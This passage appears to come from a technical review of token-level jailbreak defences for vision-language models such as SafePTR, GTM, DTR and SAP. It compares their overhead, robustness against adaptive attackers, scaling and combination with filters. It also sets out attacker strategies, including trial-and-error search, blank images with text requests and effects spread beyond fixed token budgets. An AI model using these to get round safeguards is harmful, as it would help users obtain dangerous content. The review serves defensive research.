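Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a token-level defence, so such a defence can protect a hosted service from its users but can't prevent misuse of the model itself.

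Hidden states are the easiest internals to use. SAP has to change the attention weights in every layer as the model generates text, but fast serving software usually computes attention without storing those weights, so an operator would have to replace that part of the software. GTM and DTR need gradients, whereas serving software normally runs only the forward pass. Computing gradients also takes memory. *Localization then Neutralization* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the paper on GTM, reports that memory use rises from 15.66 to 16.96 GiB. The increase would be larger for longer inputs.

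The defences also differ in how much preparation each new model needs. The vulnerable layers differ between models, so an operator using SafePTR has to run attacks on each one to find them. DTR needs only 64 text prompts, and the choice of prompts seems to matter little. When Jiang and colleagues computed the refusal direction from different mixtures of prompts, attack success varied by only two to six percentage points. A direction computed from harmful prompts about animals worked about as well on requests about violence or finance.

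Benchmarks of single questions don't test how GTM would work in a conversation. A server can normally process an image once and reuse the result for later questions, but GTM chooses which tokens to zero based on one question and zeroes them before the first layer. If a user asked about the colour of a wall and then about a pistol in the same image, the server would have to process the image again or answer the second question without the tokens it zeroed for the first.

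### Running time

The increases in the table are about 4% for SafePTR, 7% for GTM, 10% for DTR and 2% for SAP, but these figures don't show which defence adds the least overhead, because the tests used different hardware, questions and answer lengths. Chen and colleagues used RTX 3090 graphics cards, Jiang and colleagues used an H100, and the other two teams used RTX 4090s.

Both teams timed two older defences, and the results depended heavily on the setup. The safety prompt AdaShield added 0.10 seconds in Chen and colleagues' test and 1.59 seconds in Jiang and colleagues'. CoCA added 3.50 seconds in the first and 0.61 in the second, so the ranking of the two defences reversed. For each defence, the gap between the two tests is far larger than the differences between the four token-level defences.

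Unpruned LLaVA-1.5-7B takes 94.3 milliseconds in Wang and colleagues' test of SAP and 3.52 seconds in Chen and colleagues' test. A faster graphics card can't explain a 37-fold difference, so the two tests must be timing different things. The shorter time probably covers only the processing of the input or a very short answer. SAP acts again at every word the model writes, so it could add more time to a long answer.

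SAP also starts from a model that already discards three quarters of its visual tokens. For an operator who already prunes for speed, SAP would add about a millisecond. An operator who doesn't prune would get a faster but only slightly safer model by adopting both pruning and SAP.

Despite these uncertainties, the token-level defences are faster than methods that run the model several times or clean the image with another model. In the GTM paper's comparison, DiffPure takes 7.22 seconds per answer, ECSO 8.87 and JailGuard 25.35.

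### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker knows which defence a system uses and designs inputs to get past it. Many defences for image classifiers looked strong until researchers tested them against such attacks. The risk is realistic for GTM and DTR because their code is public.

Jiang and colleagues come closest to such a test by treating their experiment with zeroed tokens as a stand-in for an attacker who changes which tokens matter. They conclude from the results that attackers face a trade-off, because strengthening the part of the image that weakens refusal obscures the part that conveys the request, and vice versa.

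This is weak evidence of robustness, since nobody searched for an image that defeats DTR, and Jiang and colleagues leave attacks designed to circumvent it to future research. The trade-off also assumes that different tokens do the two jobs, although a single token can carry several kinds of information. An attacker who states the whole request in the text may face no trade-off, because the image doesn't need to convey anything and even a blank image can weaken refusal.

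Wang and colleagues argue that adapting to SAP would take attackers a lot of effort, because there are over 100 pruning methods, operators may combine them, and an attacker would have to work out which tokens SAP restores and which it weakens. But an attacker only needs an input that works, and can look for one by trial and error without identifying any tokens. Each service also has only one configuration at a time, so an attacker targeting it doesn't have to defeat every combination of methods.

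SAP chooses which tokens to restore at random, but most attacks seem to succeed or fail whichever tokens it restores. The randomness therefore probably does little to make its results harder to predict. Over five runs, the standard deviation of the attack success rate was at most 0.7 points, whereas it would be about two points if the random choice decided whether each attack worked. About half of the attacks work against SAP even without being adapted to it.

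GTM reduced attack success from 80–97% to 1–6% when Zhang and colleagues tested it against images made with two stronger optimisation methods. Fu and colleagues also used a stronger method, AutoPGD, to test CARE, which projects out harmful directions. These methods search harder for a harmful image, but they do not take the defence into account.

Acting on a fixed number or share of tokens is an obvious weakness. SafePTR prunes 10% of the tokens, GTM masks 5% and SAP weakens ten tokens, so each could miss part of an effect spread across more of them. To measure how much this matters, researchers would have to compute attacks against the defended model and report how success grows with the attacker's effort.

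### Newer models and longer inputs

There seem to be no published replications of SafePTR, GTM, DTR or SAP on open-weight models released in 2026. The best evidence on stronger models comes from slightly older releases. On InternVL2.5-26B, DTR lowered attack success from 21.8% to 1.8% on MM-SafetyBench's images that combine pictures and text, and from 23.1% to 3.5% on the strongest HADES attacks. GTM also worked well on Qwen2-VL, which accepts images of different sizes.

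Gu and colleagues tested their pruning defence, OOD-VTP, on two models newer than LLaVA-1.5. It removes the visual tokens that receive the least attention from the later half of the text, on the theory that these tokens fit poorly with what the language model learned from text. The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests before and after pruning.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
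|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 19.0% → 31.5% | 16.4% → 30.0% |
| HADES | 8.5% → 30.0% | 6.7% → 11.9% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 33.7% → 39.5% | 23.3% → 31.4% |
| Average | 20.4% → 33.7% | 15.5% → 24.4% |

Pruning increased refusals on every test, but the models still refused only a third and a quarter of the requests. Some of the other answers may have been harmless, so these rates can't be converted into attack success rates. The researchers chose the layer and the share of tokens by searching on part of the benchmark data, which an operator facing unknown attacks can't do. They report, though, that a single fixed layer also works well across several benchmarks.

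Results from one model may not hold for another. On SafeBench, FastV eliminated Qwen2.5-VL's refusals but slightly raised LLaVA-OneVision's refusal rate, from 16.4% to 18.4%. The best layers to intervene at also differ between models. SafePTR acts early in LLaVA, while pruning helped Qwen2.5-VL most around the middle of the network. An operator would need to repeat the safety tests whenever the model changes.

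GTM and SafePTR would alter more tokens in larger images, but SAP would still weaken only ten. In an image with 4,017 visual tokens, the size of the large blank image tested on GLM-4.6V-Flash, GTM would mask about 200 tokens and SafePTR would prune about 400. SAP's ten tokens make up 7% of the 144 that LLaVA keeps after pruning, but would be 1% of the roughly 1,000 kept from this larger image. An object covering 8% of the picture would occupy about 320 tokens before pruning, so SAP might need many more than ten anchors to have the same effect.

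With several images, the defences would also have to divide their token budgets among them. For ten photographs of 576 tokens each, a 5% budget is 288 tokens, or half of one photograph. GTM might use all of them on a perturbed image, or on a harmless one that the user asked about. In video, an object can appear in hundreds of frames, and a defence that misses a few of them may leave enough for the model to recognise it. InternVL's two copies of each picture already cause this problem on a small scale.

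Some newer designs also feed image information into the language model at more than one point. Qwen3-VL adds image features to the hidden states at several early layers, so zeroing a token at the input, as GTM does, would not remove the features added later.

Training on images and text together from the start doesn't necessarily rule out these defences. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout this way, but the model still has separate visual tokens. DTR was tested on it, so the method can at least run on such a model. Jiang and colleagues expect more difficulty with models such as GPT-4o that process images and text uniformly. If Gu and colleagues are right that poorly fitting visual tokens cause jailbreaks, joint training might also leave fewer such tokens to prune.

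### Filters and safety prompts

An operator can also use defences that leave the tokens unchanged, such as a separate model that blocks dangerous inputs. Wang and colleagues compared SAP with one such filter, LlavaGuard, on LLaVA-1.5-7B with TRIM pruning.

| Defence | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning only | 65.9% | 62.2% | 55.9 ms |
| LlavaGuard | 51.6% | 49.4% | 160.1 ms |
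| SAP | 52.8% | 47.8% | 57.2 ms |
| Both | 41.1% | 35.8% | 162.4 ms |

The two defences are about equally effective and seem to catch different attacks. On MM-SafetyBench, 78% of the attacks that succeed without a defence still succeed against LlavaGuard, and 80% against SAP. If the two failed independently, 63% would still succeed against both together, for an overall attack success rate of 41.3%, which is close to the measured 41.1%. This is a good reason to use them together, although more than a third of attacks still succeed.

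Wang and colleagues stress that SAP is about three times faster than the LlavaGuard filter. But LlavaGuard's extra 104 milliseconds would add only about 3% to a 3.5-second answer, roughly the same as SafePTR. A filter also needs no access to the main model's internals, so customers of a closed model can use one. A filter that checks only the image doesn't account for the user's request, but neither do some token scores.

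GTM and a detector called CIDER have different weaknesses against perturbed images. In UMK attacks, which combine a perturbed image with attacking text, CIDER stopped every attempt, while 24.6% worked against GTM. When there was no limit on the pixel changes, 94.6% of jailbreak images got past CIDER and 0.9% got past GTM. Nobody has reported testing the two together.

Safety prompts are a stronger competitor for token-level defences. Gu and colleagues report that combining OOD-VTP with AdaShield raised the refusal rate from 72.0% to 93.8%. The 72.0% appears to be for AdaShield alone, which would mean the prompt achieved far more than pruning alone did on any of the three tests. Pruning still added almost 22 percentage points. But a system that refuses nearly every harmful request may also refuse many harmless ones, so an operator would need to know both refusal rates.

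Tang, Xin and colleagues, in *SafetyReminder* (2026), used a learned prompt instead of a written one. They noticed that jailbroken models often add a warning only after giving the harmful answer, so their defence checks the answer as the model writes it. After every 16 words or word pieces, it temporarily appends four learned vectors, and a small classifier examines the resulting hidden state. If the classifier detects danger, the vectors stay and steer the model towards refusing. Otherwise the defence removes them and the answer continues.

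The training set for these vectors had only 256 harmful and 256 harmless examples. Averaged over six kinds of attack, the defence lowered attack success from 76.1% to 5.0% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 50.0% to 4.7% on Qwen2-VL-7B. It worked against both written requests in images and computed pixel changes. On one set of perturbed images, it lowered attack success on Qwen2-VL from 97.4% to 8.0%, while a written reminder to be safe lowered it only to 95.4%.

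MM-Vet scores hardly changed, and refusals on that benchmark rose by 1.4 points on LLaVA and 0.4 on Qwen2-VL. MM-Vet hardly tests sensitive pictures, but the defence doesn't remove anything from the image, so details such as a wound remain available to the model.

Tang and colleagues report no running times. An answer of 256 word pieces needs at most 16 checks, and if each check takes about as long as generating one more word piece, the defence adds up to about 6% to the running time. The defence needs access to hidden states, and Tang and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who adapts to it. A user who sees the answer as it is generated may also read the beginning of a harmful one before the first check. An operator could prevent this by holding back each stretch of text until it has been checked.

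On current evidence, an operator would do better to start with a filter and a learned prompt, then add a token-level defence if tests show that it catches attacks the others miss. GTM is the most promising candidate because it handles perturbed images that some detectors let through.

### Token scores for a human reviewer

Token scores could also help people investigate suspicious inputs. Jiang and colleagues suggest this use for DTR, whose weights can be shown as a heatmap over the image. A wrong score would waste a reviewer's time but would not remove part of a user's image. The reviewer could also see the image and the request together. Running time would matter less, because a service could compute the scores after answering and only for a sample of inputs.

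The scores would be more useful for examining suspected attacks than for finding them. SafePTR and GTM mark the same share of tokens in every picture, harmless or not. DTR's overall effect on the refusal score is a better signal, since it was much larger for jailbreaks than for ordinary questions. Even a good signal would produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million images a day, of which 1,000 are attacks, and a score flags 90% of the attacks and 5% of the harmless images. Reviewers would get 50,850 images a day, and fewer than 2% would be attacks.

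A heatmap of DTR's weights can also mislead an untrained reviewer. DTR gives high weights to the tokens it keeps, such as those showing the bomb, but the reviewer might expect high weights to mark tokens flagged as dangerous.

GTM's scores could be more informative for perturbed images. If the model's answer about the workbench depended heavily on a patch of bare wall, a reviewer would have reason to suspect hidden pixel changes. But background patches can become attention sinks in ordinary photographs too, so reviewers would need to know how often harmless images produce the same pattern.

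Jiang and colleagues show example heatmaps but don't test whether they help reviewers. Researchers could give reviewers the same cases with the real heatmap, with a heatmap from a different input, or with none, and compare their accuracy and speed. The mismatched heatmap is needed because reviewers may trust any plausible pattern of colours. If it helped them as much as the real one, the benefit would not come from the token scores.
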